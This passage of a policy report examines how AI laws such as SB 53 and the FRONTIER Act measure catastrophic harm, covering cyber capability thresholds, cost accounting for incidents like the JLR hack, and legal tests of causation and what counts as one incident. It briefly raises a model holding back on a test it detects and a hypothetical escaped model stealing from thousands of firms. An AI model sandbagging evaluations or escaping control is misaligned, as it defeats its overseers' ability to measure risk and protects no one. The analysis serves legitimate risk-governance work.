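A second 2026 paper, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, gives a much smaller dollar figure because it measures a company's legal liability. Its example assumes about 3 million queries a year and damages of about $32,000 per violation. It also assumes that one in 100 queries is risky, that the model fails on one in 100 of those, and that the law is enforced against one in 1,000 failures. The expected liability is $10,000 a year. Without the enforcement fraction, the figure would be at least a hundred times larger, so a company that counted only its own liability would miss most of the harm.

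### A threshold based on one successful attack

Anterola and colleagues propose a series of cyber thresholds. A model reaches the lowest one by completing an entire simulated network attack. Before the test, testers would set the number of runs, the supporting software and a limit of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes). No model had completed the attack before 2026. In April of that year, GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in six.

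The researchers don't want a decision to depend on one lucky run, so they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the Clopper–Pearson interval they chose, a single success always meets this requirement. For example, one success in ten runs gives a lower end of about 0.3%. Requiring at least two successes would fix this.

They say that this threshold does not depend on their dollar figures, and the two give very different results. By their calculation, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion a year in harm, nearly 50 times the $1 billion reference. The dollar figure mainly reflects cheap, common crimes, while the threshold concerns skilled intrusion.

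The higher thresholds concern finding unknown software flaws and breaking into well-defended systems without human help. The researchers give no exact trigger for either. OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that Astra had reached its Critical level, so companies now need to define these thresholds more than any others.

### Why biological weapons get no number

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues count casualties instead of dollars and divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection. The attacker generally has to succeed at every stage, so the analyst multiplies the chances. As an invented example using four of the stages, suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of making a sound plan, 10% of obtaining the pathogen, 5% of turning it into a usable weapon and 10% of releasing it effectively. The chance of succeeding at all four is one in 4,000. A model that guaranteed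 a sound plan would raise it only to one in 2,000.

Current models help most with information and less with laboratory work, which is somewhat reassuring. But an attacker may have more than one way to complete a stage. If an attacker tried two independent ways to obtain the pathogen, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance of obtaining it would be 19%. Laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design may also make the physical stages easier.

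The researchers decline to put values into the formula for real attacks. Criminals attack computers constantly, so analysts can check estimates of cybercrime against past attacks, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that analysts have almost no past cases to use. Experts can estimate a hypothetical attacker's chance of success, but no data could confirm their estimates.

No existing test covers an entire attack. Models already score near the maximum on questions about planning one, and other tests cover only parts of the laboratory work. Anthropic's trials come closest. They compared protocols that people wrote with and without a model's help, and scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the published scores had no margins of error, so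 the differences between models may be due to chance. A model that detected the test might also have given less help than it could.

Anterola and colleagues therefore describe only what a biological threshold would require. Experts would estimate AI's effect on each stage of an attack, and the threshold would apply if, for example, a model might plausibly double an attacker's overall chance of success by helping with the hardest physical stages. Nobody has published those estimates in a form that several companies could use. It is sensible not to give a casualty figure, because a made-up one would probably end up in policy documents without its caveats.

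One threshold for AI that automates AI research is progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months, with no estimate of harm. By the same source's calculation, progress at Anthropic up to Mythos Preview had been about 2.7 times the trend.

### A yearly total and a single disaster

The $67.9 billion estimate adds up all the losses in a year, whereas SB 53's $1 billion threshold applies to a single incident. An expected loss of $1 billion a year could mean 1,000 attacks that cost $1 million each, all far below the threshold. It could also mean a 1-in-100 chance each year of a $100 billion disaster.

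Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the $1 billion figure only as a rough reference. Only two of their ten kinds of attack cost more than $1 billion on average: disruption of critical infrastructure ($3 billion) and national-scale compromise ($10 billion). On their assumptions, AI adds about one successful attack of either kind every 380 years, for an expected loss of about $10 million a year. Almost all of the $67.9 billion comes from attacks that are usually too small to count under SB 53. The same inputs imply about seven attacks of the two costliest kinds a year without AI, which looks far too high and shows how rough the division of the $500 billion is.

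Safety regulators distinguish frequent small accidents from rare large ones with a frequency–fatality curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, and the vertical axis shows how often per year accidents kill at least that many people. Suppose one AI system causes ten accidents a year that each kill one person, and another has a 1-in-100 chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000. Both would cause an average of ten deaths a year, but at 50 deaths the first system's curve is at zero while the second's is at 0.01 per year.

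Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed a limit at exactly that point in its 2001 guide, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. For a single major industrial activity, the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people should be treated as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. The second AI system would exceed this limit by a factor of fifty. The first would not exceed it, though other limits would surely apply. SB 53 uses nearly the same number of people, but it counts serious injuries as well as deaths and gives no frequency.

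Copying a frequency limit from another industry would be difficult because regulators set such different ones. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. The acceptable yearly chance was one in a million under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances and one in 100 billion under a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels.

Legislators would also have to decide whether the limit applies to each AI model or to all models together. If each of 50 models had a one in 5,000 chance per year of causing such an accident, the combined chance would be about one in 100 per year. American rocket regulators faced a similar choice. They replaced separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same.

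AI developers have few accident records from which to draw such a curve, and Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for rare catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. The regulator would then have to choose between requiring the top of the range to be below the limit, which would block some safe models, and requiring only the middle to be below it, which would allow some dangerous ones.

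### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The FRONTIER Act would test whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which requires forecasting benefits as well as harms. Under the U.S. House bill text, licensed verifiers would apply the test at least every six months to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. Each verifier would propose its own methods for the Commerce Department to approve, so two verifiers could value the same medical research differently and reach opposite conclusions.

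The bill sets no penalty for failing the test itself. A developer would have to publish a summary of the verifier's findings and explain what it planned to do, and Commerce Department rules would specify when corrective action was mandatory. By contrast, an imminent catastrophic risk is enough to justify an emergency order from the Secretary, however valuable the model is.

Standards differ on whether a risk assessment should include benefits. Ziosi and colleagues explain that ISO 31000, a general standard for managing organizations, treats risk as including opportunities, while the safety guide ISO/IEC Guide 51 considers only harm. They give priority to Guide 51 for frontier AI because its main purpose is to protect people.

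A verifier who had to value the benefits might start with revenue. Maritime regulators did something similar when they used aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, to work out how much benefit should accompany each death. For example, if airlines earned $100 billion and had 50 deaths a year, the ratio would be $2 billion per death, and a shipping industry that earned $10 billion could have five deaths a year. Koessler and colleagues point out that AI revenue would miss much of the benefit from scientific advances. It would also include fees from customers who use a model for fraud.

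The bill doesn't specify a baseline for measuring benefits. If last year's model already provides most of them, the new model adds little. A developer would prefer to measure benefits against a world without AI, but to count only the risk its model adds to the risk from rivals' existing models. A fair test would use the same baseline for benefits and risks.

The test also adds up small benefits but not small harms. If a model saved a million people $100 each, that would count as a $100 million benefit. If it caused 1,000 separate accidents that each killed ten people, none of the 10,000 deaths would count, because no single accident would reach the bill's harm threshold.

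The test would be too permissive even if forecasts were perfect. A model that passed would not need another safeguard, even one that cost $1 million and prevented 100 expected deaths. British safety law avoids this by requiring employers to keep reducing risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Verifiers could apply that rule to AI one safeguard at a time, without valuing everything a model does.

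## Counting the cost of an incident after it happens

Even after an incident is over, estimates of its cost can differ by a factor of ten. In late August 2025, hackers broke into the systems of the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), which then stopped production for about five weeks. JLR reported £196 million in costs from the incident for the quarter to September, while an independent estimate put the cost to the whole British economy at £1.9 billion. Both figures are reasonable because they measure different things, so a law with a monetary threshold needs to specify which type of cost counts.

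### Losses and transfers

Economists distinguish a loss to society, where something useful is destroyed or never made, from a transfer, where one party loses what another gains. Burning down a warehouse is a loss, while stealing its contents is mostly a transfer, even though the owner may be harmed just as much.

| Item | Loss or transfer | How it gets counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed equipment and data | Loss | Adding the value of the old equipment to the cost of replacing it |
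| Response and repair | Loss, because the people involved could have done other work | Counting staff wages here and again under lost output |
| Lost output | Loss, minus whatever the firm or its rivals make up | Adding lost sales to lost profit |
| Losses to suppliers and customers | Loss, except where business moves to a rival | Adding a supplier's lost sales to those of the firm it supplies |
| Ransom and stolen money | Transfer to the criminals | Counting the victim's payment and the insurer's refund of it |
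| Legal costs | Lawyers' time is a loss; fines and damages are transfers | Counting victims' losses and the compensation for them |
| Fall in share price | Neither; it mostly reflects the other items | Adding it to the lost profits that investors expect |

Lost output is the hardest cost to count. Suppose a manufacturer sells $100 million of goods a week. It spends $60 million on parts and $30 million on wages, rent and other costs that continue when production stops, which leaves $10 million in profit. If an attack stops production for a week, the manufacturer loses $100 million in sales but saves $60 million on parts, so it is $40 million worse off. Its supplier loses $60 million in sales but saves, say, $35 million on materials, so it is $25 million worse off. Their combined loss is $65 million, though their lost sales add up to $160 million.

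Even the $65 million may be too high. If a rival with spare capacity sells some of the missing goods, part of the loss is a transfer to the rival. If the manufacturer catches up later, the lasting loss may be little more than the cost of overtime.

Press reports often fail to distinguish lost sales from lost profit. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* lists "£206m costs" for an April 2025 attack on the Co-op, a British retailer. The Co-op reported that the attack reduced sales by £206 million and half-year profit by £80 million.

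A fall in share price can reflect damage to a company's reputation, which its accounts won't show until customers leave. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) lists this damage as a separate kind of loss. But share prices also move for unrelated reasons, so it is hard to isolate the part of a fall that reflects reputation.

### How three headline figures were built

NotPetya was malicious software that Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in June 2017. It spread around the world within hours and permanently scrambled the data on the computers it reached. The usual estimate of its cost is $10 billion, which Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2018 as a White House assessment confirmed by former homeland security adviser Tom Bossert. The White House did not publish a breakdown of the figure.

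Greenberg also listed the losses of six large victims, from $870 million at the drug company Merck to $129 million at the consumer-goods company Reckitt Benckiser. These losses total about $2.3 billion, so more than three-quarters of the headline figure must come from other victims or from costs these companies left out. Merck later sought $1.4 billion from its insurers, which suggests even one company's loss can be hard to measure.

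NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but the payments were a tiny fraction of the damage it caused. *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations* (2023) traced about $13,770 in payments to the attack, or roughly one dollar for every $700,000 of estimated damage.

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's count. Parametrix, an insurance firm that monitors cloud outages, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion. That figure is often quoted as the cost of the outage, but it covers only the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft. It omits foreign companies, small businesses and hospitals outside the list. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of those losses.

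Delta Air Lines, one of the worst-hit companies, reported a loss of about $500 million. It lost $380 million in revenue, mainly through refunds and compensation, and spent another $170 million, mainly on passengers' expenses and crews, but saved $50 million on fuel for cancelled flights. The refunds were a transfer back to the passengers, and Delta's accounts don't measure the passengers' real loss, which was the trip.

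The JLR estimate is the best documented of the three. It comes from the Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British nonprofit that rates large cyber events from 1 to 5. The centre put the loss at £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion) across more than 5,000 British organizations. It did not count losses at JLR's foreign factories or at non-British suppliers and dealers.

The centre first estimated the cost of lost vehicle production. JLR's British plants were making nearly 5,000 fewer vehicles a week, and the centre valued each lost week at £108 million in profit and fixed costs, or about £21,600 per vehicle. Five weeks of complete stoppage therefore cost £540 million. The centre then assumed a steady recovery from October 8 to early January, with weekly losses half as large on average, which adds nearly £700 million. It also assumed three months of production at 120% of normal to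 make up some of the lost output.

It estimated the suppliers' losses from the same production assumptions, and added the cost of investigating the attack and rebuilding the computer systems. JLR bore more than half of the total, and none of it was ransom, according to National Technology News' *Jaguar Land Rover hack estimated at £1.9bn as fallout hits suppliers*.

The recovery was faster than the centre had assumed. Production was back to normal by mid-November, according to the February results of JLR (2026). Putting that date into the centre's method cuts JLR's loss during the recovery from nearly £700 million to just under £300 million. The total would then be about £1.5 billion, below the bottom of the published range, and lower still after a similar correction for suppliers. The centre could hardly have known the date in October, and it had warned that its estimate was sensitive to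 it, but a range calculated during an emergency can easily be too narrow.

JLR's profits are hard to use as a check on the centre's estimate. JLR (2026) reported annual profit before tax and exceptional items of £14 million, down from £2.5 billion the year before. That fall is larger than the centre's entire estimate, but JLR also blamed American tariffs, a weak Chinese market and the planned end of older Jaguar models. Finding the attack's share would require knowing what JLR would have earned without it.

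TechRadar's *Jaguar Land Rover cyberattack could be the costliest in UK history* also counted a loan as part of the loss. It gave the £1.9 billion as JLR's own cost, "with £1.5 billion from government loans". The government had guaranteed a commercial loan rather than lending the money, and JLR hadn't drawn any of it by the end of March 2026. A loan becomes a loss only if the borrower fails to repay it, and even then the default mostly moves the loss to somebody else.

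| Incident | Headline figure | Published range | Whose losses | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | None | Victims worldwide | Government assessment with no published breakdown |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | $5.4 billion | Only for the insured part, $0.54–1.08 billion | Fortune 500 companies except Microsoft | Model of direct losses |
| JLR, 2025 | £1.9 billion | £1.6–2.1 billion | Organizations in the UK | Model of lost production, supplier losses and recovery costs |

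These figures don't establish that NotPetya cost about twice as much as the CrowdStrike outage. A worldwide estimate for the outage might be well above $5.4 billion, and nobody outside the government can tell what the $10 billion for NotPetya includes.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre's rules are also a compromise between losses and transfers. The Centre counts extortion payments and stolen funds, according to Solicitors Journal's *Will the new Cyber Monitoring Centre’s categorisation scale really help?*, although both are transfers. It leaves out fines, liability and effects on individuals (Assured, 2025). Leaving out fines is sensible in a measure of economic loss, but leaving out effects on individuals is harder to defend, since a patient whose operation is canceled has suffered a real loss.

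### Jaguar Land Rover under SB 53

If an AI model had carried out the JLR attack without human oversight, the attack would be one of the causes SB 53 lists, and the remaining question would be whether it did more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property". Property can be tangible or intangible, so wiped data and ruined servers would count. Most of the loss, however, came from lost car production, which may not count as property damage.

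There is a respectable argument that this lost production counts. JLR's factories are property, and it lost the use of several. Standard American liability insurance treats the loss of use of tangible property as property damage, even if nothing is physically broken. The law's whistleblower chapter says that "loss of value of equity" doesn't count as damage to or loss of property (Counsel Stack, *California § 1107.2*, 2025). This exclusion also supports the argument, because the legislature wouldn't have needed it if purely financial losses never counted.

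California put that exclusion in a separate provision, while the FRONTIER Act puts it in the definition of property. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes California's exclusion as one of several changes made to address opponents' concerns. This weakens the argument a little, because a legislature may exclude something just to reassure people who feared it might count.

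The argument against counting lost production starts with the word "property". Californian courts often distinguish property damage from lost income. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's supreme court held that businesses near a leaking gas well couldn't sue for negligence over lost income if they had suffered no injury or property damage. The law also limits what counts as intangible property. In *Kremen v. Cohen* (2003), a federal appeals court applying California law asked whether an interest could be precisely defined and exclusively controlled, and found that a domain name qualified. The profit on an unbuilt car, by contrast, is only an expectation. Neither court was interpreting SB 53, but the narrower reading, which excludes lost production, seems somewhat more natural.

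The table shows four ways to count the cost of the JLR attack. It combines JLR's £196 million with the centre's weekly figure and converts pounds to dollars at about $1.34, the rate used in Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*.

| What counts as property damage or loss | Pounds | Dollars | Above $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| JLR's cyber-related costs only | £196 million | $263 million | No |
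| Those costs and five weeks of halted production | £736 million | $988 million | No |
| The same, and reduced production until mid-November | £1.02 billion | $1.37 billion | Yes |
| The Cyber Monitoring Centre's full estimate | £1.9 billion | $2.55 billion | Yes |

Even the lowest figure may be too high, because it could include consultants' fees and other costs that aren't damage to property. The third total would fall back to just under $1 billion if we subtracted the value of the extra cars produced by three months at 120% of normal output. That would be about 13,000 cars, worth about £280 million at the centre's rate.

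An attack with more physical damage would be easier to classify. In October 2026, hackers forced refrigerators to shut down in French supermarkets, including 150 to 200 Intermarché shops, and prosecutors indicated that the attack had also caused fires, according to Digital Journal's *French supermarket chains say cyberattack forced refrigerator shutdown* (2026). Spoiled food and burnt equipment are clearly property damage, even if the shops' lost sales are not.

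Losses from theft are even simpler to count. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. If an unsupervised model had done it, the loss of property would have been well above SB 53's threshold, though in economic terms most of it was a transfer from Bybit to the hackers. On the narrow reading, SB 53 therefore covers a theft in which the money still exists but not a larger loss in which tens of thousands of cars were never built. A threshold read this way doesn't measure economic harm, though there are good reasons to worry about a model that can steal $1.5 billion.

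Ilia Kolochenko, chief executive of the security company ImmuniWeb, told Infosecurity Magazine that the £1.9 billion might be a small fraction of the eventual loss, because rivals could exploit any trade secrets the hackers had taken. Trade secrets are intangible property, so this kind of loss would probably count under SB 53, but nobody could estimate it reliably within the law's 15-day reporting period, and perhaps not for many years.

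Whether losses reach the threshold also depends on what counts as one incident. The RUSI think tank says the centre completed two assessments in 2025. One covered attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op, which the centre treated as a single event because the timing and methods were similar. A developer whose model had attacked both companies would have a reason to count the attacks separately, since the losses from each might fall below the threshold.

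### From single incidents to a yearly total

Anterola and colleagues forecast AI's effects using an estimate of $500 billion in yearly cybercrime damage from *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026). Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 earlier estimates, then built their own from three sources. According to GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, scaling up an American survey of individuals to the world gives about $200 billion in direct losses. Scaling up a British survey of businesses in the same way gives another $200 billion in direct losses and response costs. Spending on cybersecurity adds about $100 billion.

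The 90% confidence interval for the total runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues note that the total leaves out stolen intellectual property and damage to reputation because these are harder to measure. Its accuracy also depends on how well two rich English-speaking countries represent the rest of the world.

Including security spending makes sense if the question is how much better off the world would be without cybercrime. Ross Anderson and colleagues took a similar approach in 2013, separating direct losses, indirect losses and the cost of defense. For typical online fraud, they found that the cost of preventing attacks was about ten times the direct cost, according to *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024). But most security spending would continue whether or not a given attack happened, so it shouldn't be counted in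 the cost of a single incident.

Official complaint figures are far lower than estimates of total losses, partly because many victims never report, sometimes out of shame. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. *‘What a fool I was’* (Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz, 2026) contrasts a record $15.9 billion in reported scam losses with estimates of $500 billion or more a year.

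At the other extreme, Cybersecurity Ventures' *Cybercrime Statistics Worldwide* (2026) repeats a widely quoted prediction of $10.5 trillion for 2025, or 21 times the GovAI estimate. Some of the gap reflects a broader definition, which includes lost productivity, stolen intellectual property, fines and reputational harm. But the company says it has been "compounding upward" from $3 trillion in 2015 and $6 trillion in 2021. Growth of 15% a year from 2021 gives almost exactly $10.5 trillion, so the figure is a projection and doesn't measure actual costs in 2025. NIST, the US standards agency, complains that most widely cited estimates come with few technical details about data collection or analysis.

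Surveys can reach victims who never went to the police. Their main weakness is that a few answers can determine the result, a problem Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research explained in *Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys* (2011). If researchers survey 1,000 people to estimate losses in a population of 200 million, each answer stands for 200,000 people. One respondent who falsely reports losing $50,000 then raises the national estimate by $10 billion. Errors don't cancel out, because people can exaggerate a loss without limit but can't report a loss below zero.

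Even honest survey answers can produce a bad estimate, because losses are so uneven. Hinton (2026), in *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims*, describes a study of 69,683 insurance claims. Half of the large companies' claims were above about $283,000, and the top 2.5% were above $22 million. Cyberwrite, a company that sells estimates of cyber risk, compared that upper figure with 26 documented incidents and found losses up to 140 times as high, or about $3 billion. Those 26 cases are presumably unusual, and Cyberwrite has a commercial interest in finding large losses, but they illustrate the sampling problem. A survey will probably miss every disaster of that size and give too low an estimate, but if it happens to include one, the estimate will be far too high.

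Larger samples help, as does checking the biggest answers or limiting their influence. But removing every extreme value would also exclude attacks like NotPetya, which may account for much of the true total.

Companies don't always know whether they have suffered a successful cyberattack, which makes total losses harder to estimate. *German Cyber Attack Losses Now Come With A Range* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the German industry association Bitkom, which had published a single loss figure every year for a decade, gave a range of €211 billion to €270.8 billion in 2026. The share of companies certain that they had suffered a successful attack had fallen from 87% to 67%, while the share that only suspected one had risen from 10% to 29%. Bitkom based the lower figure on companies that could demonstrate an attack and added some of the suspected cases for the upper one.

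Publishing the range was an improvement. But even the lower figure is close to half of GovAI's estimate for the whole world, though Germany produces only about 4% or 5% of the world's output. Bitkom's figure includes industrial espionage, which GovAI's mostly leaves out, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Yearly totals of cybercrime damage are too rough to show whether AI has crossed a threshold. Lukosiute and colleagues updated their report in March 2026 to describe how much AI would have to increase cybercrime to cause another $10 billion or $1 billion in damage. Against a yearly total of $500 billion, those increases are 2% and 0.2%. Both are too small to detect when the estimated total could be off by hundreds of billions. Investigators would have to examine individual incidents and work out what the model had contributed to each.

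### When the model was one cause among several

A cyberattack usually has many causes. A gang chooses the target, an employee gives away a password, an old server lacks an update, and a model writes some of the code. SB 53 requires that the model "materially contribute" to the harm but doesn't define the phrase.

Under the strictest plausible test, a harm would count only if it wouldn't have happened without the model. American courts often read "results from" that way. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a man's death had not resulted from heroin, in the statute's sense, because he had also taken several other drugs and experts couldn't say that he would have lived without the heroin. The Court added that Congress could have written "contributes to" if it had wanted a looser test. California's legislature chose similar wording, "materially contribute", so its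 test is probably looser.

English law has a much looser test. In *Bonnington Castings v. Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker became ill from breathing dust from two sources, and his employer was at fault for only one of them. The House of Lords held the employer liable because the dust from that source had contributed materially to the illness, and treated any contribution as material unless it was too small to matter. Californian juries apply a similar test in ordinary injury cases, where a "substantial factor" must be more than remote or trivial but needn't be the only cause.

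Suppose a gang uses a model to break into a company, which raises its chance of success from 10% to 40%, and the attack succeeds. Out of 100 such attempts, 40 would succeed, and 10 of those would have succeeded without the model. The chance that the model made the difference is therefore 30 in 40, or 75%. If the gang's chance without the model had been 30%, the figure would be 25%. A court that required proof, on the balance of probabilities, that the model made the difference would count the first attack but not the second. Under the looser test, both would probably count, because the model contributed meaningfully each time.

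The looser test also works better when there are two sufficient causes. If a gang uses two models and either would have been enough on its own, the harm would still have happened without the other, so a strict test would clear both developers.

A model can also make an attack larger without making it more likely. If a gang would have done $600 million of damage alone but does $1.5 billion with a model's help, the model added $900 million. SB 53 seems to count the whole $1.5 billion, since its wording covers harm the model contributed to and doesn't limit the total to the model's share. That makes the law easier to apply, because nobody has to divide the damage. But the law could also cover a small but material contribution to a very large disaster.

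The statute separately excludes harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. This exclusion appears to add nothing, because the main definition already requires a material contribution. Perhaps the drafters wanted to reassure developers whose models run inside other companies' products.

The victim's own decisions also make it harder to say who is responsible for the loss. JLR (2025) says it "initiated" the production stoppages after the attack, and its first response was to shut down all its global systems, so most of the measured loss followed from a precaution. Courts generally still hold the wrongdoer responsible when a victim reacts reasonably, and shutting down a network to stop an intruder seems reasonable. It would be harder to blame the attacker for an extra month of closure caused by poor backups.

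CrowdStrike made an argument of this kind about Delta, which canceled about 7,000 flights over five days while other airlines recovered sooner. CrowdStrike blamed Delta's own technology and said the airline had turned down its help. One sensible approach would be to attribute a typical airline's losses to the faulty update and treat the rest of Delta's losses as disputed. This would give a more useful estimate of the damage the update caused, though it wouldn't settle who should pay.

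A lack of evidence may be the biggest obstacle to tracing an incident's cost to a model. A company that runs a model on its own servers may have records of the model's responses to an attacker. If the attacker downloaded the model and ran it privately, there may be no records. Investigators might find AI-generated code on the victim's computers without being able to tell which model produced it, or whether the attacker could have succeeded without the model.

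### What AI incident databases record

Public databases of AI incidents would be the obvious place to look for past costs. The best known is the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project that collects news reports and groups those about the same event. A typical entry lists the date, a short description, the alleged developer and deployer of the system, and the people or organizations harmed. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically searches the news for incidents.

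Both can show what kinds of harm are occurring, but they don't provide standardized accounts of losses. When an entry mentions money, the figure usually comes from a news story and may be the amount of a theft, a write-down, a fine or a demand in a lawsuit. Researchers at Georgetown University included a field for financial cost in an early scheme for labeling the AI Incident Database's entries, but the field can be filled in only if someone has worked out the cost.

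Two entries show why loss figures are hard to compare. In early 2024 fraudsters used AI-generated video of company executives to trick an employee of Arup, an engineering firm, into sending them about $25 million. The amount is clear, and all of it went to the fraudsters, so the loss was a transfer. In 2021 the property company Zillow wrote down $304 million on houses it had bought with the help of pricing software. It had paid more than it expected to get back, so much of its loss was a gain for the sellers. It is unclear how much of the loss to attribute to the software, since managers had decided how many houses to buy and how far to trust its predictions.

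The databases also depend on publicity. Reporters are more likely to cover a strange chatbot conversation than a hospital billing error, and a company that absorbs a loss may never mention it. If the conversation and the billing error are both recorded, a count of entries gives them equal weight. The count could rise because AI is doing more harm, more people are using it, or journalists have become more interested.

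Official reports could fill some of these gaps, but the short incident reports that SB 53 requires don't have to include a cost estimate or casualty count, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. A developer could hardly produce a good estimate within 15 days. But the law lets developers amend a report later, and the state could then ask for a range of losses, with the date of the estimate, the countries it covers, and separate lines for damaged property, lost production and stolen money.

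## Adding up small harms spread over many people

SB 53's single-incident rule doesn't allow harms from separate events to be added together, so it leaves out most of the harm that criminals do online. Internet-crime losses reported to the FBI in 2024 totaled $16.6 billion, an average of about $19,300 per complaint. That total is more than 16 times SB 53's money threshold, but it might not include any single event that would qualify.

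The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives higher figures, with 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses, an average of $20,699 per complaint. Some losses may be far above that average, and thousands of complaints may concern the same gang, because the FBI counts complaints rather than incidents. But the five crimes that the report groups as cyber threats (data breaches, ransomware, malware, botnets and hijacked phone numbers) together account for only $518 million, so no attack of those kinds can have caused $1 billion in reported losses. The ransomware figure is certainly too low, however, because it normally leaves out lost business, wages and repairs.

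The report also lists 22,364 complaints from 2025 in which victims mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or about $40,000 each. A full year of reported AI-related crime, across all models and criminals, therefore falls short of the $1 billion that SB 53 requires from a single incident. The true total is probably higher, because many victims don't realize that AI was involved. Victims linked AI to $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost in investment scams, about 7%. If the real share was 10%, total AI-related losses would exceed $1.1 billion, but no single incident would have reached the threshold.

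### What SB 53 means by one incident

SB 53 doesn't define "single incident". In the text published by Counsel Stack, the harm must arise from a single incident "involving a frontier model doing any of the following", and a list of causes follows. This wording seems to tie the incident to what the model does rather than to where and when people get hurt. If a model helps somebody release a pathogen and the disease spreads for months across several continents, all the deaths could count as arising from one incident.

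It is harder to decide what counts as one incident when a model escapes its developer's control. Suppose an escaped model steals $150,000 from each of 10,000 small companies over six months. A regulator could treat the escape as the incident and count the whole $1.5 billion. The developer could answer that each theft was a separate incident.

The vetoed SB 1047 allowed more separate harms to be added together. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), it covered $500 million of damage from a model conducting "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure, or giving precise instructions for one. Its clause on crimes by lightly supervised models referred to damage from the model's "conduct", which could include many separate acts. An earlier version, quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, referred to damage "through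 cyberattacks".

If 1,000 unconnected criminals got precise instructions from the same model and each attacked a different small water company, costing it $600,000, the $600 million total would exceed SB 1047's threshold. A court might have accepted the attacks as a series, though "series" usually suggests more in common than a shared tool. Under SB 53, the attacks would almost certainly count as 1,000 separate incidents, so their costs could not be combined. They would also fail to qualify because the criminals, not the model, directed them.

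### Two planes, one occurrence or two

Insurers have argued for decades over whether to count related losses as one event or several, because policies often limit what they pay "per occurrence". The largest dispute followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. Two months earlier, the developer Larry Silverstein had obtained about $3.5 billion of cover per occurrence for the World Trade Center from about two dozen insurers. He could collect up to $3.5 billion if the two plane crashes were one occurrence, or up to $7 billion if they were two.

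Most of the insurers had agreed to provide cover but hadn't yet issued a final policy, so the courts had to determine what terms each had accepted. The 2003 appeal decision, in OpenJurist's *345 F3d 154 World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company*, concerned four of them. Three had relied on a draft from Silverstein's broker, which defined an occurrence as all losses from one cause or "one series of similar causes", over any period or area. The judges held that two hijacked planes hitting the complex sixteen minutes apart, under one coordinated plan, were at least such a series. The fourth insurer, Travelers, had used a form that left "occurrence" undefined. The judges found that reasonable people could disagree about the word's meaning in that form, and that a jury should consider what the parties had meant.

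Two juries then gave different answers. In April 2004, the first found one occurrence for Swiss Re and other insurers that had used the broker's form. In December, the second found two occurrences for another group of insurers, which could double Silverstein's recovery from them to $2.2 billion (Insurance Journal, 2004). An appeals court upheld both verdicts in 2006, leaving Silverstein entitled to about $4.6 billion in all (Insurance Journal, 2006). The court rejected the "all-or-nothing supposition" that the attacks had to be the same number of events for every insurer, because the insurers had agreed to different terms (PropertyCasualty360, *Appeals Court Upholds Different WTC Verdicts*, 2006).

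Like the Travelers form, SB 53 leaves the key term undefined. A court interpreting a statute would look for the legislature's purpose rather than a bargain between two parties, but the insurance cases show how much purpose matters. In a 1959 case, heavy rain brought down two walls in adjacent buildings 50 minutes apart, and New York's highest court found two accidents. The policy covered the builders' liability to other people, so the faulty construction of each wall mattered rather than the rain that hit both. In OpenJurist's text, the 2003 judges add that finding a separate occurrence for each claimant in liability cases helps ensure that injured people get paid.

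American courts have developed several tests for whether many losses count as one occurrence. One counts the underlying causes and another counts the separate losses. New York courts ask whether the losses were close in time and place and belonged to one unbroken chain of events. In 2007 the state's highest court applied that test to asbestos claims against General Electric and treated each person's exposure as a separate occurrence, although the claims all concerned asbestos in the company's turbines.

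The table applies these tests to the planes and to three invented AI cases.

| Case | Counting causes | Unbroken chain of events | Counting losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two planes, one plan | One | Arguable | Two |
| One model, 1,000 unconnected criminals | One if the cause is the model's release; 1,000 if it is each criminal's decision | 1,000 | At least 1,000 |
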